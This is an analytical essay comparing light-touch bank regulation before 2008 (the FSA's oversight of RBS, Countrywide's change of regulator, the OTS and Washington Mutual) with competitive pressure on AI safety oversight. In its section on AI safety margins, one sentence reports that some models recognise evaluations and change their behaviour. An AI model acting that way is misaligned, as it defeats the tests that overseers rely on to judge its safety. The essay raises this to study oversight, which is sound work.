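# Competition to regulate lightly, from banking before 2008 to AI safety

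## The claim and the terms it needs

Regulatory competition occurs when governments, or agencies within one government, adjust their rules to attract or keep firms. Scholars have studied it in labour law, environmental protection, company law and banking. Before the financial crisis of 2008, several financial centres treated light oversight of banks as a commercial advantage, and many banks went into the crisis with little protection against losses. Governments now make a similar case for light rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, are racing one another as they decide how much to spend on safety.

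Several writers have connected these episodes or described part of the pattern. The financial lawyer Philipp Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, calls the current back-and-forth over AI rules "a rerun" of what finance went through. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Grey and Segerie (2025), in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how racing pressures companies to deploy systems before adequate safety testing.

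The general claim is that competition to regulate lightly wears safety margins away. It is tempting to accept or reject this whole, but it has five links, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others:

1. When a government or agency presents light oversight as an advantage, its rules or its supervision actually become lighter.
2. The firms it oversees respond by thinning their safety margins.
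3. Rivals follow. Other governments ease their own oversight, or other firms thin their own margins.
4. Thinner margins cause harm that thicker ones would have prevented.
5. A common minimum standard can stop the process. This is a floor that applies to all competitors, so that none gains by going below it.

Any step in this chain can fail. A minister can praise light oversight without changing the rules. A bank can keep its capital after its regulator relaxes the rules, because its lenders insist on it. Margins can also be thin for reasons that have little to do with competition. In *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's bank regulator, the agency's chairman gave two reasons for its weak approach before the crisis. Politicians had demanded a "light touch", and regulators across the world had wrongly believed that financial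 markets were stable and corrected themselves. If the mistaken belief caused most of the damage, removing the competition would have changed little.

### Rules, supervision and ways around them

Regulation is the set of rules firms must follow, while supervision is the work of checking and influencing particular firms. In *About Bank Supervision*, the Federal Reserve compares supervisors to referees, who watch the play and penalise fouls but do not run the team. It says banks need both regulation and supervision because no set of rules can anticipate every risk. Examiners therefore look at how well each bank manages the risks it has taken on.

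A government can relax oversight without changing its rules. It can employ fewer examiners, ask firms for less information or approve their risk models more readily. *Regulatory stringency as a competitive tool for financial centres*, a Bank of England staff working paper (Cañón Salazar, Tanaka and Thanassoulis, 2024), uses "stringency" for the full package of regulations, supervisory requirements and the way regulators enforce them, including the licence fee. Oversight relief is any reduction in that package, whether in law or in practice. Light-touch regulation relies on firms' own management and keeps official checks few.

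Regulators compete, and firms exploit the differences between their rules through regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or restructuring their business to come under easier rules. The EU's AI Act offers a possible example in its national "sandboxes", schemes in which developers try out AI systems under an authority's guidance. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that providers will exploit the differences they see between sandboxes, and that those with a reputation for an easier journey may attract more of them. But arbitrage is harder when countries' systems are difficult to compare. Radaelli points out in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* that nobody can choose between two countries by their tax rates alone if the two calculate taxable income and enforce the law differently. Comparison gets easier as the systems become more alike. By that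 reasoning, arbitrage should be easier among the 27 countries applying a single AI Act than between the United States and China.

The feared result is usually called a "race to the bottom". Radaelli describes the logic as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse when both defect than when both cooperate. One country lowers its standards to attract capital, the others lose business and lower theirs, and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated.

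The claim's five links require only that competition lead regulators to set weaker oversight than they otherwise would, not that oversight reach the bottom. Cañón Salazar and colleagues define the bottom strictly, as the level of stringency at which banks' profits are highest. In their model of two regulators competing for mobile banks, neither goes that low, because both care about the cost of bank failures. But under some conditions both may still set oversight below the level each would have chosen with no mobile banks to win.

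### What a bank's capital does

A safety margin is protection beyond what ordinary conditions require. The easiest one to measure is a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators usually divide capital by the bank's risk-weighted assets to get its capital ratio. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets added up with riskier ones counting for more, so a risky business loan might count in full and a safe government bond for little or nothing.

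If a bank with 100 of risk-weighted assets and 2 of capital loses 3, the loss wipes out its capital and the remaining 1 must fall on its creditors or on taxpayers. A bank with the same assets and 9.5 of capital would have 6.5 left after the same loss and could carry on.

Both ratios come from real cases. Royal Bank of Scotland failed in October 2008. The FSA estimated that the bank's ratio at the end of 2007 was about 2% under the definition in the post-crisis Basel III standards, which require a bank like it to hold at least 9.5% in normal conditions. Even 2% may overstate its strength. The BBC, in *The safety of banks wasn't on FSA agenda*, estimated that the capital that could really absorb the bank's losses was probably around 1% of its assets before risk weighting.

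A bank may want to hold little capital because doing so raises its owners' return in good years. Suppose both banks in the example make a profit of 1 in a quiet year. The owners of the first earn 50% on their capital, and the owners of the second about 10.5%. In practice, lenders who notice that a bank is thinly capitalised may charge it more, which narrows the gap. Until losses come, the bank with less capital looks better managed, and a rival with more has to explain its lower return to shareholders.

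The owners also do not bear all the losses. The FSA's chairman said that "banks are different". When an ordinary company takes a bad risk, most of the loss falls on the people who financed it, but a bank failure also hurts taxpayers and the wider economy. A margin that suits the owners can therefore be too thin for everyone else.

### Safety margins in AI

The term already has an official use in AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced models, requires companies that sign it to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests fail to draw out what it can already do, or that users get round the safeguards.

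In practice the protection takes several forms:

- Testing time, meaning the days that evaluators have to design, run and analyse their tests. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Safety staff and computing power. Evaluators need expertise in the particular danger as well as in AI, and they need enough computing power for long test runs and repeats.
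- Release thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that a company defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. Companies usually set them out in a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards their models need before further development or release.
- Conditions for pausing, under which a company stops development, holds back a release or withdraws a model until it has brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

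Like capital, all of these burden a firm every quarter and help it only when things go wrong. Staff and processors that test a model could be building the next one, and a competitor may launch first during a month of testing.

Safety measures such as testing time and release thresholds do not add up to a single figure like a capital ratio. Capital and losses are both sums of money, so a pound of capital absorbs a pound of loss whatever caused it. But two more weeks of testing cannot make up for a release threshold that is far too high. No one knows the size of the potential loss with much precision either, and the code lets companies describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical" without giving a number.

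The researcher Pranav Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, has tried to construct AI equivalents of bank capital buffers, and the attempt shows where the difficulty lies. He needs three separate measures. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems. A and R each range from 0 to 1. Because the formula multiplies these terms, a highly capable model in a sealed environment scores almost zero. Mehta sets a minimum value for R so that such a model does not count as harmless.

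Mehta's second measure counts the hours that expert testers have spent attacking the model, and weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts as 1.0, and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. So 1,000 hours from a fully independent team count as 1,000 with full access and 200 through the public interface. Mehta says these weights are placeholders. A regulator who preferred 0.4 for the public interface would double the second figure with no additional testing. The third measure, a robustness score between 0 and 1, reflects how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

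Combining these into one number would require deciding how many hours of testing offset a given amount of computing power, and there is no obvious basis for that decision. The tests are also unreliable. Some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release about an international scientific assessment. A good score might therefore mean either that such a model is safe or that it recognised the test.

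Risk-weighted assets are estimates too, as Mehta notes, so the contrast with banking is limited. The FSA's chairman recalled that regulators had thought the pre-crisis capital rules sophisticated and state of the art, and in retrospect he judged them "severely deficient", so a single ratio can be precise and still badly wrong. But because AI has no such ratio, a company can increase one margin in public while reducing another, and an outsider has no total to check.

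### The case for letting regulators compete

Some oversight costs more than its protection is worth. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins, 2020), an overview for the US Congress, credits supervision with safer banks and a more stable financial system, but also describes its costs. Banks pay fees to their supervisors and spend money on compliance, which can reduce their lending. If competition between regulators removes requirements that do little good, oversight relief is a gain.

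The classic statement of this view came from Alan Greenspan (1994), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, when he opposed a plan to merge the US bank regulators into a single agency. A US bank's charter, its legal licence, largely determines which agency supervises it, and a bank can change its charter. Greenspan argued that Congress has to write banking law in general terms, which leaves agencies with a lot of discretion. An agency gets no praise for the growth that sensible risk-taking brings, but severe criticism when banks fail, so over time it will lean towards excessive caution. The possibility that banks might leave restrains it. He called this a "safety valve", and thought that it worked even though switching was neither easy nor common. (The Federal Reserve had a stake in the matter, since the plan would have cut back its own supervisory role.)

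The general theory behind this, which Radaelli traces to the economist Charles Tiebout, is that jurisdictions offer different bundles of rules, firms pick the bundle that suits them, and the outcome is efficient. This holds only if firms can move freely, have good information about each jurisdiction and have plenty to choose from. Radaelli considers these conditions rare.

Others object to the remedy. The economist Lawrence White reports a view that much national financial regulation prevents markets from putting resources to their best use, in which case harmonising it would entrench the damage. Romano (2025), in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, argues that common rules can raise the risk to the whole system, because if every regulator makes the same mistake, banks everywhere follow similar strategies and get into trouble together. She would let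 countries depart from the common standard after a review by their peers, with continued monitoring, and would end any departure found to increase that risk. This is a serious objection to the fifth link, because a badly chosen minimum standard would bind every country.

Competition may also push standards up. *Regulatory Competition in Capital Standards* (Houben, 2020) summarises a model by Andreas Haufler and Ulf Maier in which strict capital rules signal the quality of a country's banks, and governments can end up in a race to the top. Radaelli, writing before the crisis, thought the evidence across many fields pointed more to rising standards than to a race to the bottom, and cited a study that listed prudential rules for banks among those that had tightened. That example now looks weak because, although the formal rules may well have become more elaborate, the FSA described several years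 later how much risk they had let through.

Finally, regulatory races may be rare. A race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux's *Regulatory Races* (2016), which surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* argues more narrowly that the savings and loan crisis, a wave of failures among US mortgage lenders in the 1980s, happened without competition between regulators.

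The savings and loan example shows that a crisis can happen without competition, but not whether competition makes one more likely. The survey is stronger evidence against the claim, but it mainly concerns firms that actually move. In the model by Cañón Salazar and colleagues, some banks would never leave, but the regulator cannot tell which ones are bluffing, so the threat alone can be enough to win concessions. A government may also loosen AI rules because it fears losing a technological lead to another country, even if no company moves.

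Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose costs count. A bank bears the full expense of a rule but receives only part of the benefit, because the rest goes to taxpayers and others whom its failure would hurt. When it threatens to leave, it pushes as hard against a capital requirement that protects the public as against a pointless form. Greenspan's safety valve will therefore let banks escape some useful rules along with some pointless ones. A regulator that worries about failures can resist some of this pressure, but theory can't show how much it resists in practice.

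Abiri disputes even the premise that oversight slows AI developers down much, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, so his argument too is partly by analogy.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Official inquiries and case records can show whether talk of light oversight changed what regulators did, and how particular firms responded, but not what would have happened otherwise. Statistical studies compare many banks under stricter and more lenient supervisors, so they are better for testing whether leniency leads to thinner margins and more failures. Formal models show when rivals would match each other's lower standards and when a common minimum standard would hold, given assumptions about what each side wants. Laboratory experiments test whether people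 behave that way when the stakes are small. The recent conduct of governments and AI companies is direct evidence on whether oversight has loosened, margins have thinned and rivals have followed, though the record is short. International banking agreements and the first AI safety laws are the main evidence on whether a common minimum standard can work. The hardest part to test is whether thinner AI margins cause serious harm, because AI has no equivalent of the long record of failed banks.

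## London and New York before 2008

In January 2007 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, and Charles Schumer, a US senator for the state, warned that New York would stop being the world's financial capital within ten years if nothing changed. Their warning came in a covering letter to the City of New York's *Sustaining New York's and the US' Global Financial Services Leadership*, a study they had commissioned from the consultancy McKinsey. They called American regulation "a thicket of complicated rules" and cited as a better example Britain, which relied more on broad principles.

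The British regulator they admired was the Financial Services Authority (FSA). One of the banks it supervised, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), failed 21 months later. The FSA's 2011 report on that failure shows that British officials had been comparing themselves with America too. In 2005 the FSA's chairman reassured the prime minister that the agency used far fewer supervisors than the Americans did.

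### What New York wanted to copy

McKinsey relied mostly on executives for its evidence. Its team interviewed more than 50 chief executives and other business leaders, surveyed over 30 more chief executives, and sent an online questionnaire that more than 275 senior managers around the world answered. It also spoke to investor, labour and consumer groups, and to specialists in regulation, law and accounting. People who run financial firms often gain from lighter rules, so their answers are good evidence of what the industry wanted but weaker evidence that rules were driving business away.

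Business was certainly moving away from the US. In the first ten months of 2006, US exchanges' share of the value of initial public offerings, in which companies first sell their shares to the public, was barely a third of its 2001 level. European exchanges had raised their share by 30% and Asian exchanges had doubled theirs. Europe also earned 56% of the $52 billion in worldwide revenue from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. The American insurer AIG ran much of its disastrous derivatives business from London. But the US was still ahead in investment banking and trading as a whole in 2005, with revenue of $109 billion against Europe's $98 billion.

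McKinsey attributed part of the decline to the growth of foreign markets, which American officials could not have prevented. European and Asian capital markets were smaller relative to their economies, so they had more room to expand. Large companies could increasingly raise all the money they needed at home, and better communications made it less important to be in New York. McKinsey attributed the rest to things policymakers could change. Foreign companies disliked the US legal system and the cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that tightened the auditing of companies' internal controls.

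The study's summary does not break down the lost business by cause, which weakens its most striking forecast. McKinsey calculated that if the US stopped losing market share, it would have 30,000 to 60,000 more securities jobs in 2011. That figure comes from the gap between American and foreign growth rates, so it includes business that would have gone abroad whatever the rules were. Between 2002 and 2005, New York's financial workforce had shrunk by only 0.7%, or a little over 2,000 jobs, while London's had grown by 4.3%.

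The executives rated skilled workers, not regulation, as the most important of 18 factors in a financial centre's success, and they put New York ahead of London on that factor. A fair and predictable legal system came second, followed by the responsiveness of regulators and the general regulatory environment. They rated London higher on all three.

They disliked American rules mostly because of shareholder lawsuits, audit costs and accounting standards, which had little to do with whether banks could survive losses. But McKinsey's summary does connect competition with bank capital in two places.

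McKinsey wrote that the FSA's greater willingness to "net" derivatives before applying capital charges had given London a major competitive advantage. Suppose a trading partner owes a bank 100 on one contract, and the bank owes the same partner 90 on another. Netting the two contracts reduces the amount at risk from 100 to 10. If the capital charge is 8% of the amount at risk, the capital the bank needs falls from 8 to 0.8.

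The lower charge may be adequate. If the courts would let the bank set one contract against the other when its partner goes bankrupt, the bank stands to lose only 10. So McKinsey's example shows that capital rules can attract business, but not that London's were lax.

The other was Basel II, the new international standard for bank capital. US regulators had proposed their own amendments to it, and McKinsey warned that these could put American banks at a "capital disadvantage" to foreign rivals. The City of New York study therefore recommended protecting US competitiveness when putting Basel II into effect, which meant taking foreign rivals into account when setting how much capital banks must hold as a safety margin.

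The three most urgent of the eight national recommendations were clearer and less demanding guidance on Sarbanes-Oxley, limits on securities lawsuits, and a common set of principles for US financial regulators. McKinsey offered the FSA's six principles as one possible model for the common set. Small companies might opt out of some Sarbanes-Oxley requirements if they told investors, and foreign companies might get exemptions if an approved regulator already oversaw them at home. Apart from the one on Basel II, the other recommendations were easier visas for skilled workers, acceptance of international accounting standards, a national commission on competitiveness, and more modern financial charters.

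McKinsey also said that any reform must keep the basic protections for investors and that executives valued strong regulation, so the study was not a call for the weakest rules available. But it does show politicians in one financial centre responding to business lost to another by proposing to adopt parts of its approach. They had little time to act on the study before the financial crisis began that August, so it is much stronger evidence that New York was under pressure to follow London than that it did so.

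### How the FSA supervised a large bank

The FSA called its approach "risk-based" and "principles-based". For a bank like RBS it worked roughly as follows:

1. Supervisors scored the risks the bank posed by multiplying the harm an event could do by the likelihood of the event. The result determined how closely they watched the bank.
2. Every two years they carried out a full assessment. They then sent the bank's board a letter describing the main risks, with a list of actions to reduce them.
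3. They left much of the work to the bank. Depending on how far they trusted its managers and internal controls, they would ask for confirmation that it had acted, or leave it to deal with the problem without saying exactly how.
4. Between assessments they held regular meetings with managers. A separate central department checked the bank's capital and liquidity returns and alerted the supervisors to breaches and other signs of risk.

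In 2006 the FSA added a reward called the "regulatory dividend". A bank that had good controls and dealt openly with the agency could expect less frequent assessments, a shorter list of actions, more reliance on its own managers and even "relatively lower levels of regulatory capital". The team that reviewed the RBS case for the FSA thought the idea was flawed, because it gave banks lighter supervision for behaviour that should have been the minimum.

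For example, in 2005 the FSA's supervisors had 42 issues for RBS to deal with, and they were unhappy with how the bank cooperated. As was normal at the time, they sent a draft of their letter to the chief executive, Fred Goodwin, who proposed changes. The review team thought the FSA should have refused two of them. One may have hidden from the board that the FSA had not always found its talks with management constructive. The other may have softened a warning about how the bank managed risk in its corporate lending.

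Relations then improved, and the FSA granted RBS a regulatory dividend in 2006 and again in 2007, by which time the list of issues had shrunk from 42 to 16. The FSA confirmed the second dividend in a letter sent on 25 October 2007. By then the British mortgage lender Northern Rock had failed, and RBS and two partners had just bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in what was then the largest bank takeover ever. The assessment in the letter did not cover the risks of the takeover.

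The FSA also relied on RBS's management to control the bank's property lending. In 2005 its supervisors identified the size and rapid growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk, and considered capping the bank's commercial lending. They decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's board, and instead asked for better stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a severe recession. RBS made little apparent progress with these, but the FSA did not return to the idea of a cap. RBS lost £32.5 billion on its loans between 2007 and 2010, with the losses particularly concentrated in commercial property.

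The FSA assigned very few people to supervise RBS, which had 226,400 employees and operated in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. Seven people supervised RBS in January 2005 and only about five did in September 2007, after the FSA had merged the team with the Barclays team under a policy of "fewer, better staff". One supervisor covered the investment banking of both banks. When that person left in September 2007, a colleague took over the work on top of existing duties until the following April. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 members.

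Those few people held 511 meetings with RBS between the start of 2005 and its failure, slightly more than the average for similar banks. But much of their effort went into approving the bank's risk models for Basel II and checking whether it treated retail customers fairly. A parliamentary commission's report, *An accident waiting to happen*, similarly described the FSA as a dog "barking up the wrong tree" in its supervision of HBOS, another failed bank, from 2004 to late 2007.

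Between January 2006 and July 2007, the FSA's board discussed 61 major topics, only one of which related to the financial soundness of banks. The FSA did not give any of the largest British banks an overall risk rating of "High" until May 2008, nine months into the crisis.

### Was the FSA trying to compete?

Ministers publicly supported light oversight. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor of the exchequer, promised a new model of regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, said in a speech that he was concerned that heavy-handed FSA supervision was holding back innovation and business growth. In June 2006 Ed Balls, a Treasury minister, said that nothing should endanger Britain's "light-touch, risk-based regulatory regime". In October 2006 Brown told Parliament that light-touch regulation was part of the government's competitiveness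 policy.

FSA chairman Callum McCarthy answered Blair by letter in June 2005. According to the FSA's later report, he assured Blair that the agency used only a fraction of the resources that US regulators applied to banks of similar size and importance. For example, he said, only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The FSA's board saw the letter and raised no objection.

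This is unusually direct evidence that a regulator presented light supervision as a merit. The numbers were also accurate, so McCarthy was not just telling a politician what he wanted to hear.

But it is hard to argue that these particular speeches caused the thin supervision, because the RBS team already had only seven people in January 2005, four months before Brown and Blair spoke, and the FSA had set out its general approach in 2000. The regulatory dividend, the policy of fewer staff and the merger with the Barclays team came after the speeches, but the FSA had its own reasons for them. It wanted simpler rules, and it thought that complex banks needed more senior supervisors.

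Political pressure could have started earlier. The 2000 law that gave the FSA its powers already required it to consider the competitiveness of British finance. On this evidence, politicians probably helped to keep supervision light and may have made it lighter after 2005, but there is less reason to think that they turned a tough regulator into a weak one.

It is also unclear how much of the demand for a light touch came from competition with other financial centres. Brown was launching a plan to reduce inspections and form-filling across British business, after a review that covered regulators of every kind. Some of the demand was ordinary dislike of red tape, which a government with no foreign rivals might also have felt.

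In this account, the pressure comes mainly from ministers, and no bank needs to threaten to leave London. The survey by Carruthers and Lamoreaux found regulatory races to be rare, but it mainly concerned firms that actually move, so it is a poor guide here.

### How thin was the margin?

At the end of 2007 RBS reported a ratio of 7.3% for tier 1 capital, the better-quality part of the capital that the rules recognised. The review team found no breach of the legal minimum for total capital at any time from 2005 until the bank failed.

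The FSA reached its estimate of about 2% by recalculating the bank's capital ratio under Basel III. It started with £79.8 billion of core capital. The largest deduction was £52.5 billion of intangible assets, which include goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets. Goodwill cannot be used to pay a bank's creditors. After this and smaller adjustments, £15.4 billion was left. The FSA also raised the bank's risk-weighted assets from £609 billion to £783 billion, mainly because Basel III treats trading as riskier. The remaining capital was 1.97% of these assets, against the later requirement of 9.5%.

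Even that figure includes money belonging to outside investors in RBS's subsidiaries, chiefly its partners in the ABN AMRO takeover. Such money can cover losses in the subsidiary they invested in, but not elsewhere in the group. Without it, the ratio was 0.83%.

Nobody could have made this calculation in 2007, because the definitions did not exist until 2010, and RBS would no doubt have behaved differently under them. But the team applied the same method to five other large British banks, whose ratios averaged 5.7%, and RBS had the lowest ratio of the six. All six banks had the same regulator and the same international rules, so light oversight cannot explain why RBS was so much weaker than the rest.

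A better explanation is that RBS's managers wanted to hold little capital. "We don't like carrying more capital than we need to," Goodwin told analysts in February 2006, when the bank announced a £1 billion share buyback. Investors broadly welcomed the decision. The next year RBS paid for most of its share of ABN AMRO with debt. RBS's assets rose from 25 times its tier 1 capital at the end of 2004 to 42 times at the end of 2007.

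Light oversight helped RBS keep its capital low. In 2007, when the bank had to estimate how much capital it needed for its own risks, it aimed for a 96% probability of covering its losses. Other banks normally aimed for between 99.5% and 99.9%. Over a one-year horizon, RBS's level implies running out of capital once in 25 years, compared with once in 200 to 1,000 years for the other banks.

At the supervisors' request, RBS repeated the calculation at 99.9%. This added £3.1 billion to the £4 billion it had estimated it needed above the basic minimum. The supervisors decided that demanding the full amount would be disproportionate. It was far more than similar banks had to hold, and they would have had to explain why they had "so massively underestimated" the risks before. They set a lower temporary figure, which RBS's own risk managers described as "at the lower end" of what the market expected.

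In December 2007, with the crisis already under way, British banks lobbied the FSA for easier treatment of certain items under Basel II. The agency agreed to what its executives called "the more lenient treatment", provided European law allowed it. One change added £0.84 billion to RBS's core capital by mid-2008.

Both decisions are examples of oversight relief, but they were small compared with RBS's shortfall. The review team estimated that the bank would have needed another £56 billion to reach 9.5%. It concluded that the extra £3.1 billion might have led RBS to raise money sooner but would not have saved it.

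### How much was the light touch to blame?

The FSA report ranks its own supervision below the international capital rules as a cause of the failure. The figures above support that order, at least as far as capital is concerned. A supervisor who enforced the old rules perfectly would still have let RBS operate with far too little. (The FSA and the Bank of England had helped to write those rules, so this does not clear the British authorities.)

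The FSA's record on liquidity is harder to defend. A bank is liquid if it can pay what it owes today. RBS failed in October 2008 because of a run by lenders who would no longer fund it. No international standard for liquidity existed before the crisis, so the FSA was free to set a tougher one of its own. It acknowledged in 2003 that its system had deficiencies, but in April 2004 it decided not to consult on changes. By the end of August 2008, RBS had between 18% and 32% of the liquidity that Basel III would later require, a shortfall of at least £125 billion.

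The reasons on record for that decision, however, are that the FSA was giving priority to reforming capital rules and assumed that markets would go on lending, not that it was concerned about competitiveness. Members of its board later told the review team that they had thought a freeze in lending between banks too unlikely to need discussing. If they had thought a freeze more likely, they might have acted despite the ministers.

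The belief that banks were safe and the political concern for London's competitiveness supported each other, and they are hard to tell apart. An official who thinks banks are safe will see little harm in having few supervisors. When the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, praised the FSA in April 2007, Balls welcomed this as good for the competitiveness of British finance. The review team was almost certain that the FSA would have faced complaints about damage to London if it had asked for tougher requirements before mid-2007. That is plausible, but the FSA never proposed such requirements, so no minister had to reject them.

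The prediction is also convenient for the FSA, which was investigating itself and had been reluctant to do so. In December 2010 it explained the outcome of its investigation in only 298 words. The Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and financial regulators, objected. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, said the full report would never have appeared without the committee's persistent pressure, according to UK Parliament's *FSA should have intervened in RBS takeover of ABN AMRO* (2012). The committee's special advisers also felt they had to push the FSA to look harder at its own role, as Mortgage Solutions reported in *TSC advisers pressured FSA to scrutinise role in RBS failure* (2011).

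The review had some safeguards. The FSA's head of internal audit led the review team, which worked separately from the agency's executives, and the two advisers had access to all of its information. Adair Turner, the chairman who oversaw the report, had joined only in September 2008, so he was not defending his own decisions.

The FSA's report is probably most reliable where it embarrasses the FSA. The size of the team, the board's agendas and the changes that Goodwin obtained all do so, and the agency had the documents, so there is little reason to doubt the report on these points. Ministers' statements are on the public record. The claim that political pressure shaped the FSA's decisions is less certain, because it shifts some of the blame away from the agency and the report supports it mostly with the agency's own opinion.

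The Treasury Committee did not accept pressure as an excuse. It called the failures a "serious indictment" of the FSA's leaders "regardless of the prevailing assumptions and political pressures". It also thought that the agency could and should have intervened in the ABN AMRO takeover. RBS did not need the FSA's approval for the deal, but the FSA's report itself accepts that the agency arguably had other ways to stop it. If so, supervision mattered more than the £3.1 billion suggests, because a determined supervisor could have prevented the decision that did most to weaken the bank in its last year. (MPs had an interest in this argument too, since it puts the responsibility on officials and not on politicians.)

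A later official report on HBOS adds a second bank to the evidence on weak supervision. According to The Independent, the report found that a "more probing, sceptical and interventionist stance" could have led to different outcomes, and it too mentioned the political emphasis on a light touch. It adds little to the evidence on the politics, however, because the regulators that replaced the FSA produced it, and its sentence about political emphasis is almost word for word the one in the RBS report.

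The more serious problem with inquiries is that they begin with banks that failed. McCarthy had cited HSBC's six supervisors to Blair as proof of the FSA's restraint, and HSBC came through the crisis without capital from the British government. Citigroup, which was subject to the much larger American supervisory effort McCarthy used for comparison, needed a government rescue in November 2008.

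## American banks and brokers that chose their regulator

Before 2008 a British bank had one supervisor, the FSA, while an American bank could choose among several by changing its charter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversaw national banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which Congress abolished after the crisis, oversaw thrifts (savings banks that concentrate on mortgages). State-chartered banks answered to their state and to a federal agency, usually the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

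The OCC and the OTS got almost all their income from fees paid by the banks they oversaw. Fees made up 95% of the OCC's budget, as the law professor Patricia McCoy told Congress in *Prepared Statement of Patricia A. McCoy* (2009). The 20 largest national banks paid almost 60% of those fees, or more than half of the agency's budget. An agency funded this way loses income when a large bank leaves and gains it when one arrives, so the switching that Greenspan had called a safety valve gave both agencies a reason to keep large banks happy.

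### Countrywide's move in 2007

Countrywide was the largest mortgage lender in the United States and, in 2006, the third-largest maker of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve supervised a separate subsidiary, Countrywide Home Loans. In March 2007 both came under the Office of Thrift Supervision.

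A former Countrywide executive told the Washington Post that the company expected the OTS to be "more lenient", according to ProPublica. The executive gave the example of property appraisals. The OCC and the Federal Reserve barred large banks' loan officers from helping to choose the appraiser, and the OTS interpreted the restriction more liberally. Appraisals matter because the value of the house protects the lender if the borrower stops paying. A loan of 90 on a house appraised at 100 seems to have a cushion of 10, but if the appraisal was too high and the house would sell for only 90, there is no cushion.

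Countrywide brought the OTS a large new source of fees, and the Post's investigation, reprinted as *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008), called the company "a lucrative catch". The OTS reportedly promised Countrywide's executives that it would be "less antagonistic" than their existing regulators. Six months later it promoted the deputy director of the region where Countrywide was based, and McCoy notes that some observers saw the promotion as a reward. Scott Polakoff, the deputy director of the OTS, said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

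Even allowing for that denial, this is a clear case of a firm switching regulators to get lighter oversight. But the switch came too late to explain most of Countrywide's bad loans. The company was already a leading subprime lender in 2006, and the market where lenders sold subprime loans collapsed in September 2007, six months after the switch. A larger company then had to take over Countrywide's bank hastily to keep it from failing.

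Countrywide's previous regulators had not been especially strict either. The Federal Reserve did not routinely examine mortgage lenders owned by a bank's parent company rather than by the bank itself, such as Countrywide Home Loans, and began a pilot project to do so only in 2007. Countrywide's switch therefore shows that a lender would shop for a regulator, but gives little indication of how much its lending worsened as a result.

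### Washington Mutual and its regulator

Washington Mutual did not have to switch regulators. It was already the largest thrift in the country, with about $300 billion in assets, and its fees supplied 12% to 15% of the OTS's budget, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Levin chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the bank after its collapse in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history.

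Between 2004 and 2008, OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its subprime lender, Long Beach, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The deficiencies included weak lending standards, poor appraisals and frequent breaches of the bank's own policies. Over roughly the same period, high-risk loans grew from a third of the bank's new mortgages to three-quarters.

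The OTS's handling of loan officers' pay was typical. In 2004 its examiners found that the bank paid loan officers for the volume of their loans, not the quality. The bank promised a new pay plan, and the OTS closed the finding. In 2005 the examiners found that the bank had not introduced the plan as designed, and asked for it again. Three years later the bank's own staff investigated widespread fraud at one of its most productive loan offices and blamed pay that rewarded speed over quality.

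The agency could have fined the bank or ordered it to stop. It took its first formal enforcement action on 7 September 2008, 18 days before the bank failed.

Levin gives several reasons for this reluctance. In a 2007 email, John Reich, the director of the OTS, called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent". Levin says the bank's fees "may be" part of the reason, and he is right to be cautious, since he cites no threat by the bank to leave.

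Another email points to a different cause. In 2005 the examiner in charge of the bank wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging", because the bank had not suffered many losses. The OTS's own handbook said that examiners did not have to wait for losses before acting. Like the FSA's officials, the examiner treated good results in a boom as evidence of safety.

The agency was also lenient with much smaller thrifts. It gave IndyMac, a California lender that failed in July 2008, satisfactory ratings from 2001 to 2007 despite concerns about its capital, loans and management, according to *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. So Washington Mutual's share of the OTS's budget cannot fully explain the leniency. The OTS may have worried about losing thrifts in general, since their number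 was steadily falling, or it may simply have been a weak supervisor.

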